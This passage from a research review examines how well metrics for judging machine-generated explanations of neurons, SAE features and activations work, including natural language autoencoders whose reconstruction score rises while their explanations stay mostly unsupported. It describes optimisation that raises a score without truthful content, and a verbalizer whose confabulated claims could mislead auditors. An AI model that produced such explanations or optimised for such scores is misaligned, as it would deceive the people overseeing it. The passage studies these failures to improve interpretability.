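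Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the HotpotQA leaderboard by correlating joint-F1 with human ratings in successive 12-month windows. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They had ratings for only ten leaderboard systems, so the result is suggestive at best.

Better evidence comes from machine translation. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared dozens of automatic scorers with human ratings. Developers had tuned some of the competing translation systems on automatic metrics. When the organisers left out systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET, a popular learned metric, agreed better with people about which systems were best. Its agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, where 1 is full agreement. BLEU, an unlikely target for tuning today,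 stayed at 0.77. Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with any metric that played a role in its training. Training rewards an NLA's verbalizer for its reconstruction score, so the warning applies to that score too.

### What learned metrics and LLM judges have changed

Language models can also grade text in place of human raters, at low cost. Unlike word-overlap metrics, these LLM judges can recognise that "words like Monday and Thursday" means days of the week. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LLM judges matched human scores on answers to statistics problems far more closely than any traditional metric did. Judges can also be very good at comparing systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests knowledge of local facts, most of the correlations between Llama 3.3 70B's scores for whole systems and human judgements of correctness were above 0.95.

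LLM-based metrics are less dependable on single texts than on whole systems. In *CUS-QA*, their correlation with human judgements of individual answers was about 0.6 to 0.8, far higher than any Novikova and colleagues found but still well below the system-level figure. At WMT25, GPT-4.1 scored 0.85 for agreement with people about whole systems but 0.49 for single passages. chrF, a simple metric that counts shared runs of characters, scored 0.55 on the passages. This surprised Lavie and colleagues, who suggest that unusually hard and long source texts may have contributed.

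Finding the exact error is even harder. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic systems at WMT25 scored 9% to 13% at marking which part of a translation was wrong, while human annotators scored 47%. Finding one confabulated phrase among several true ones in an NLA paragraph is much the same problem.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, also found weak agreement between human raters and models newer than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all ranked three experimental settings in the same order, but their scores for individual cases correlated with the average human rating at only 0.16 to 0.33. The weak agreement is not due only to the models, because the human raters barely agreed with one another on how comprehensive the reasoning was.

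*Beyond the Individual* (2026) found better results for clinical intake notes. On one of its two datasets, an LLM judge's scores had correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 with those of physicians who used the same rubrics. The notes came from three models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between the models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) says that the reliability of judges varies with the dataset, the quality being rated, the judge model and the kind of human rating. BLEU had the same limitation, and a good result for clinical notes can't replace a validation study on explanations of neurons.

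Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 judges were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. Besides having individual biases, judges with similar training can give the same wrong answer. The researchers' method estimates which verdicts are risky from how uncertain the judges are, how far they depart from the rest of the panel and, where possible, how much their answers change when the question is presented differently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the panel was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the half that the method rated safest. This is progress on the single-text problem, although Ba and colleagues could confirm it only because the benchmark has known answers.

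A better judge of text could, like a human reader, catch the white jacket that the NLA wrongly placed in the carrot couplet. But it couldn't check from the text alone whether Claude had planned the word "rabbit".

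## Scores for descriptions of neurons and features

A description of a neuron or feature is easier to check than an NLA's paragraph, because it predicts numbers that anyone with access to the model can compute. For example, "This neuron responds to days of the week" predicts a high activation on "Monday" and a low one on "pizza". Researchers give the description to a language model, ask it to predict where the neuron or feature fires, and compare its predictions with the real activations, so they don't need a reference text as BLEU does.

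### Explain, simulate, compare

OpenAI scored its 2023 descriptions this way. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, GPT-4 wrote each one from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator: given only the description and a test text, it predicted the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, with the tokens of all the test texts pooled:

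r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²],

where a is a token's true activation, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random texts might not activate them. OpenAI's published scores therefore use a "top-and-random" test set of five texts on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random texts.

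The choice of texts can determine the score. Suppose a feature fires on "tight end", a position in American football, and its description is "words related to American football positions". The snippets below come from a sample prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), but the activations are invented.

| Snippet | True activations | Predicted activations |
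| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 0, 4, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 |
| names of months used in | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 |

The score is 0.94 when the test set is the first two snippets and 0.57 when it is the first and third. The description is too broad in both cases, but testing on the snippet about months can't reveal this.

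Even on top-and-random texts, most of OpenAI's scores were low. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons, out of 307,200, with a description that scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, and for SAE features this is mostly wasted because they are zero almost everywhere. Paulo and colleagues used yes-or-no questions instead. In their pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B writes a description from 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. A scorer, also a language model, then answers these questions about 100 snippets that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. The activating snippets include ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

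In detection, the scorer reads the description and five snippets at a time and says which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether all the marked tokens fit the description. Balanced accuracy summarizes the answers:

BA = ½ × [P(yes | feature active) + P(no | feature inactive)].

A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, as does one that guesses.

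The prompts use the football feature as a demonstration, with the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." In the detection version, the right answer is yes for the snippets about the Patriots' tight end and a line-up with a tackle and a guard. It is no for the snippets about months in *The Lord of the Rings*, which videos can carry ads, and the LSU defensive end. A scorer that applied the description literally might well say yes to the defensive end too. It would then be right on both active snippets and two of the three inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 2/3), or 0.83.

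In the fuzzing version, the LSU snippet has "defensive" and "to the" marked, and the answer is no because "to the" isn't a football position. But another snippet with "end" marked in "Defensive end" counts as correct, which is hard to reconcile with the detection answer. The trouble comes from the phrases "related to" and "specifically", both of which Huang and colleagues had already criticized. "Related to" appears in more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions and has no clear boundary, while "specifically" leaves open whether the rest of the category counts.

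For features of Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. When Paulo and colleagues gave features random descriptions, both medians fell to 0.51. But the two tests can give very different results for the same description. A description of formal-sounding verbs that connect a subject with further details scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb, but it couldn't tell which sentences activated the feature, since many sentences contain one. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to identify which part of the address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

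### High scores for descriptions that are too broad

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered (the precision). The descriptions covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. F1 was zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions contain information about their neurons, but far less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

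F1 was also almost unrelated to the simulation score, with a correlation of −0.1. However, all 300 descriptions came from the top 0.6%, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation, so a description that scores 0.8 may still usually be better than one that scores 0.2.

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. So the description will almost always get a near-perfect score, although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

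Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used this kind of error as a sanity check for 18 metrics. They started with labels showing which inputs contain the concept that a neuron represents. They then deleted half of the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added as many false labels as there were true ones to imitate one that is too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score after either change, and they required a drop of at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often some of the metrics met this requirement across real neurons in vision and language models.

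| Metric | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation on randomly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |

The last two metrics are used in OpenAI's scores and many fuzzing scores, and both often miss descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute these failures to how rarely features fire. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and its description matches that text and one other. Precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, but the description is right about 998 of the 999 inactive texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A test with 100 random inactive snippets has about a 90% chance of missing the error.

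The obvious fix is to test descriptions on near misses. EleutherAI, the research group behind the detection and fuzzing code, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Showing that "the word 'stop'" is too broad a description requires snippets with "stop" in other contexts, and random snippets rarely contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such snippets through features with similar directions, and cite work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

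Even better test sets would show only whether a description predicts when a neuron fires. Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons had the causal role that their descriptions suggest. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of neurons with descriptions about locations with those from a prompt about another country. If these neurons carry the location, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as doing so for neurons chosen at random. Descriptions about numbers did somewhat better.

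Choosing neurons by how closely their measured activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either. The layers therefore did contain neurons with a causal role, but the descriptions failed to identify them. Using individual neurons as the unit of analysis may be partly responsible, since the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

### Random transformers

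A description can also deserve its high score and still reveal nothing about what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and as the scorer in the fuzzing test. They measured its success on the test by AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

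For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. Smaller models showed a clearer gap. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time. Scores then fell close to chance, which shows that the test can detect when there is no pattern to describe. But a random transformer does have patterns, because it gives each word a consistent internal representation that an SAE can find.

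Features from the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A description such as "the word 'return'" may be perfectly accurate for a feature in a random network.

Paulo and colleagues instead tested an untrained SAE on a trained model, and its median fuzzing score was only 0.55. So fuzzing can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, though it often can't distinguish a trained transformer from a random one.

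### Scoring descriptions without reading them

A high score may not require the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for explanation-free baselines, the best scores that simple rules can get on the same test items without using the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small.

In these runs, each activating snippet was a window of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token, the ninth (91.3% of snippets). The pipeline marked the active tokens, so the ninth token nearly always had a mark. Inactive snippets had marks at randomly chosen positions, which almost never included the ninth token. Chen's rule was to answer yes whenever the ninth token had a mark. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions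 averaged 0.838.

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia stored only the snippets and the scorers' verdicts. Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code but had to infer which version had run. A wrong inference would affect only the positions of marks on inactive snippets. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

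A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks in each snippet, which averaged 3.6 for inactive snippets and 1.9 for activating ones. This rule scored 0.969, so the conclusion that the items reveal their answers doesn't depend on the inferred positions.

Newer pipelines have removed only some of these cues. In 27 runs on 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the snippets were longer and the peak could be anywhere, so the centre rule's score fell to 0.552. The count rule still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The version of EleutherAI's code that Chen examined always marks the same position in inactive snippets, so another rule scored 0.978.

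OpenAI's simulation data have a cue of a different kind. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating texts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five, and on nothing else, gives an average simulation score of 0.227 on 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so GPT-4 can't have used it. It does show how much of a simulation score someone can get by separating active texts from random ones, without knowing which words matter. Chen splits the score accordingly:

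r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations within texts, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' average true and predicted activations. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that predicted each text's true average at every token would score η, which was 0.288 on OpenAI's data. A pooled score below 0.288 therefore doesn't by itself show that the simulator can predict which tokens in a text have high activations.

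These results do not show that the language models relied on the marks instead of the descriptions. Chen examined the few fuzzing items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating snippets with an unmarked centre and rejected all 5 inactive ones with a marked centre. Paulo and colleagues' result with random descriptions also counts against reliance on the marks, since a scorer that relied on them should have done well with any description. But the scorers were somewhat more accurate on features where the count rule was more accurate, so they may have made some use of the number of marks.

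A model trained on the items is more likely to learn the cues. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored snippets, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438. If these scores are used as a training signal for a simulator, much of the improvement will probably come from how the test is constructed.

Chen tested whether scorers use the descriptions by cutting 64-token windows from ordinary web text, so that a feature's peak activation could fall anywhere in the window. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 over 49 features. It scored 0.013 in the shuffled-explanation control, where each feature got another feature's description. The explanation-free baseline, the best rule based on a single position, scored 0.015. An open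 model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Descriptions therefore help a scorer predict activations. Researchers can show this by reporting the shuffled control, which tests whether a particular scorer relies on the descriptions, and the explanation-free baseline, which gives the score it has to beat.

The cues also haven't been shown to put features in the wrong order. Jev's rankings of the 49 features on the stored snippets and on the new windows had a correlation of 0.73, although its average score was higher on the stored snippets, at 0.478. The result of Chen's preregistered test was "ranking harm not shown", but the test could easily miss a moderate distortion. When Chen ran it on artificial rankings, it reliably detected a problem only when the position cue made up about 70% of the mixture.

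### How much the settings matter

Random variation in the pipeline may be a bigger threat to the rankings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that wrote them. They also compared three types of SAE, since researchers often use these scores to decide which type is better.

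For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. The paper's main finding, that pipeline choices matter more than SAE type, is based on comparing the sum of four sources of variance with one. That comparison is lopsided, but in both of these cases one of the four sources alone accounted for more variance than SAE type.

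To measure how stable each feature's score was, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

They call anything below 0.5 poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
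| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature for computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia, which could partly explain the low values for the corpus but not those for the random draw. Fuzzing also did badly when only the wording changed, which suggests that its scores depend on phrasing as well as meaning.

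Average scores hid most of this. Across four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while individual features moved up and down the ranking. NLG researchers similarly found that their metrics were steadier for whole systems than for single texts.

The ranking was least stable at the top. The ten highest-scoring features on two collections of general web text overlapped only 0.68 times as much as chance would give. With 250 features, chance gives an average overlap of less than one feature, so a below-chance result means little here, but a stable ranking would have kept many of the ten. Chen's correlation of 0.73 doesn't contradict this, because Chen kept the descriptions fixed and compared the order of all 49 features, which is easier to preserve than a top ten.

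Choosing the best description for a single feature is also unreliable. Chen scored all the available descriptions of the 49 features, and for 25% to 31% of the features, the highest-scoring description differed between two halves of the same test set.

### The case for cheap filters

Paulo and colleagues make a modest claim for most of these scores. Nobody can read the descriptions of every SAE feature, and some descriptions are useless. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Comparing the description and the snippets as vectors costs only about $50. They propose using this method to quickly separate bad descriptions from good ones, so that researchers can improve the bad ones.

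Filtering is a good use for the scores. The drop from 0.76 to 0.51 with random descriptions shows that fuzzing can catch a description unrelated to its feature, and fuzzing also had the highest correlation with human ratings. A filter doesn't need an exact ranking, and a later test can still catch bad descriptions it lets through.

But these scores are worst at catching descriptions that are too broad, which are also easy to miss by eye. If a feature fires only on one kind of deception in fiction, the description "deception" could pass the filter and then mislead an auditor who finds the feature active in a transcript.

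Filtering out low-scoring descriptions can also discard good features, and a researcher might then never learn what those features do. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because no simple pattern in the input predicts when it fires.

### Scoring effects on the output

Descriptions of features like this one are better tested against what the feature does to the model's output. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified features while a model was writing, then had a judge model use a feature's description to identify which of the resulting texts that feature had influenced. Descriptions written in the usual way, from passages that activate a feature, often failed this test. Descriptions based on the words that a feature makes more likely did better, and combining both kinds of information gave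 the best results on both input and output tests.

Paulo and colleagues' version, intervention scoring, asks how much easier a description is to guess after reading text that the feature has influenced:

S = average of [log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | text without it)],

where z is the description and p is the probability that a scorer model gives it. A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat a single word, which anyone could describe. The researchers therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-word probabilities. Real descriptions scored higher than random ones, and trained SAE features scored higher than random features. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so many features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe.

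OpenAI had tried an earlier output-based test in 2023, called ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation),

where D is the average distance between the model's normal next-word probabilities and those after the replacement. A score of 1 means that the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 means that they do no better than setting the neuron to its average value. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found the ordinary simulation score a reasonable substitute and mostly used that, because ablation scoring was expensive. But ablation scoring still tests only predictions of when the neuron fires. The description of OpenAI's full-stop neuron could get a perfect score whether the neuron calls for a capital letter or counts sentences.

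Intervention scoring and the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues can distinguish those two roles, so they come closer to testing faithfulness. They show what a feature can do when someone changes it, often by more than it would vary in ordinary use. They also average over many prompts, so an auditor can't use either to determine whether a feature affected a particular answer.

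## Reconstruction as a test of activation explanations

An NLA explains one activation at one token, which is closer to what an auditor needs than an average over many prompts. Each explanation also comes with a score for how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain a good deal of information about the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, describes this score as the main criterion NLA users apply. Whether it shows that individual sentences are accurate depends on what the training rewards.

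### How the training works

Training starts with two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, keeps the whole network. Its input is a fixed prompt for describing a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the verbalizer's description as input, and a learned linear map turns its final state into a vector.

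Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first warm-start both copies by training them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads snippets of text that break off at random points and lists the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The researchers prompt it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", and admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". Claude's summaries are guesses, because it sees the text but never the activation. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

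Reinforcement learning then takes over and needs no more answers from Claude. In the version for open models, each step works like this:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation *h*.
2. The reconstructor turns each description *z* into a vector R(z).
3. A description earns more reward the closer R(z) is to *h*.
4. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the better ones in the group, and the reconstructor adjusts so that R(z) lands closer to *h* next time.

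Both copies are minimizing the same loss, averaged over activations and descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reported score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

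The loss compares two vectors. The text affects it only through R(z), so a false sentence raises the loss only if it makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty for drifting from the warm-start style doesn't measure truth either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective forces the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

There is still a reasonable argument that training should make the descriptions true. They are short, and the warm start teaches the reconstructor to read them as ordinary English. A false claim wastes space and ought to make the reconstruction less accurate, so training should gradually remove it.

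### A text that identifies an activation and misdescribes it

A toy example shows where this argument can fail. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first is 0.96 if the text is about dogs and −0.96 if it is about cats. The second is 0.28 if the user is angry and −0.28 if the user is calm. All four combinations are equally common, so the mean activation is zero.

We can compare three verbalizers that always get the animal right but differ in what they write about the user's mood. Each trains with its own reconstructor. The last column shows the FVE when a different reconstructor, which interprets the words literally, reads the same text.

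| What the verbalizer writes about mood | Mood claims that are true | FVE, own reconstructor | FVE, literal reconstructor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right mood | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| "Angry" every time | 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| The wrong mood every time | 0% | 1 | 0.69 |

The verbalizer that always gets the mood wrong has a perfect score because its reconstructor has learned to map "angry" to calm. The text identifies every activation exactly, even though it misdescribes every user's mood. If training moved a verbalizer from the second row to the third, its FVE would rise while its descriptions became less accurate.

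The example also shows that details affect the score less than themes do. Getting the animal right accounts for 0.92 of the FVE, which leaves only 0.08 for the mood. The loss weights each fact by how much it changes the activation, even though an auditor may care far more about the mood.

Šekrst and Geld point out that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to recover an activation, and that FVE does not measure whether the text conveys that information through true claims. How often real NLAs behave like the toy ones is an empirical question.

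### What Anthropic measured

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around facts they expected the activations to encode, and checked whether a reader could recover those facts from the NLA's text. Scores rose during training for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though not always by much: the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on the classification test. The Opus 4.6 NLA scored highest on four of the five tests, despite having the lowest FVE throughout. The three target models differ in other ways, but this result is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE.

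More recently, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction can keep improving while other scores fall, even within one training run. When they trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, every test improved over the first 100 iterations. After that, some scores fell, including how often the text named a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem. They suggest that information that helps more with reconstruction may replace information useful to an auditor.

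Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into claims and check them against the source text. The verbalizers made false claims at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about themes were accurate more often than claims about named entities or details. Zhang and Turner, who trained their own NLAs in 2026, put Anthropic's figures at 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

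Most of the false claims were related to the text, like the false reference to the Joseon annals, which still indicates which dynasty is involved. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, and removing related false claims damaged it more than removing unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so the reconstructor can serve only as a weak check on any one claim.

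### How much of the text is unsupported

Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models, which lets others check them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to split the NLAs' explanations into claims and compare each one with the source text. Assertion risk, the share of claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support, was 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B, 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B and 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. These contradicted or unsupported claims took up more than half of the explanation text for every model.

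One of their own NLAs for Qwen produced an example of such text. In the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his name as Tracy Ellzell. It conveys that the passage is about someone's real name and comes close to the sound of "Grizzell".

The same explanations are very informative by other measures. A judge that read only the explanations from the released NLAs picked the source's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also tested for finer detail with pairs of similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the judge a question whose answer differs between the two sources, and measured how much more probability it gave the right answer when it read the right explanation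 instead of the one for the other source. This gap grew during training, mostly because the wrong explanation misled the judge more, and partly because the right one helped more. The explanations seem to become more specific, which helps only a reader who has the right one.

To see how reliability changes, Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models with Anthropic's recipe. FVE and a "confabulation index" rose together, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. The index at training step t is

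I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)],

where R is assertion risk, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and step 0 is the warm start.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 percentage points, from a level that must already have been above 65%. Writing defects rose by 0.7 to 1.0 per explanation, to around 1.5, so they probably account for most of the change in the index. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will also correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Still, assertion risk started high and didn't fall as reconstruction improved. This is reasonably consistent with Anthropic's flat rate, given that the models and judges were different.

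The judge also skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. The 76% to 93% figure therefore applies only to claims that anyone could check by reading, and the rate for the skipped claims is unknown.

### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction depended on true claims, an NLA initially trained on false claims should either learn to produce true ones or reconstruct badly. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Turner that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. For the warm start, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for false statements related to each snippet. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning and compared the result with a control NLA that had a normal warm start.

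| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that a Claude judge, which could give partial credit, found the claim true of the source text. The false start barely reduced the NLA's reconstruction quality, and reinforcement learning did very little to make it truthful. The control became less truthful as its FVE rose.

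In the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when it invented everything it said about that word. The last word seems to matter a lot. When Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the end of the text, FVE still reached 0.67. The experiment therefore shows that a few true fragments and a recognizable theme can produce nearly the same score as a normal explanation, not that a reconstructor can work from pure fiction.

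Reconstruction training does remove some bad text. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The NLA dropped the sentence within 100 iterations, presumably because identical words can't help distinguish one activation from another. Invented details that vary with the input can help distinguish activations, so training won't necessarily remove them.

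Like scores for feature descriptions, FVE needs an explanation-free baseline. Bazzani and Mossing came close to providing one when they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and it quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the source. Much of a respectable FVE can therefore come from quotation, which gives an auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript.

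### Telling activations apart, and telling true from false

The high scores do show that NLA text is very good at identifying its activation. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026), which independently developed much the same method, reports a test with 1,000 activations. Chalnev generated a description of each one, turned it back into a vector and looked for the nearest activation, which was the original 95.7% of the time. Chalnev says this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good, and that the descriptions are usually guesses about the surrounding context.

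In Denamganaï's experiment, described earlier, the original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against versions with one changed claim. When the reconstructor had to match an explanation to one of 40 activations, it succeeded almost as often with the changed versions (94.9%) as with the originals (95.0%).

The angles between the vectors show why. The reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token turned it by 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error, so the total error hardly changed:

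| Change to the explanation | Average increase in error |
| --- | --- |
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees |

By this measure, a true explanation that has been reworded scores worse than a false one that keeps the original wording. This is roughly what we would expect from the toy example for a fact that changes the activation only slightly.

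The 60.2% figure is harder to interpret. Replacing words without trying to make a claim false gave win rates of 48% to 51%, so the reconstructor may have a weak preference for true claims. But Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, and Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checkable claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same Qwen model were not supported. If Denamganaï's originals were similar, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect truth detector would score about 50% on those. This problem doesn't affect the angles, which show that small changes barely affect the score whichever version is true.

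Dingeto reached a similar conclusion with a larger test on a released Qwen NLA. He changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative and counted a claim as "grounded" if the reconstruction got noticeably worse. Only about 2% of the claims were grounded. This is a lower bound, and perhaps a very low one, because in a control test the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist.

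### Private codes

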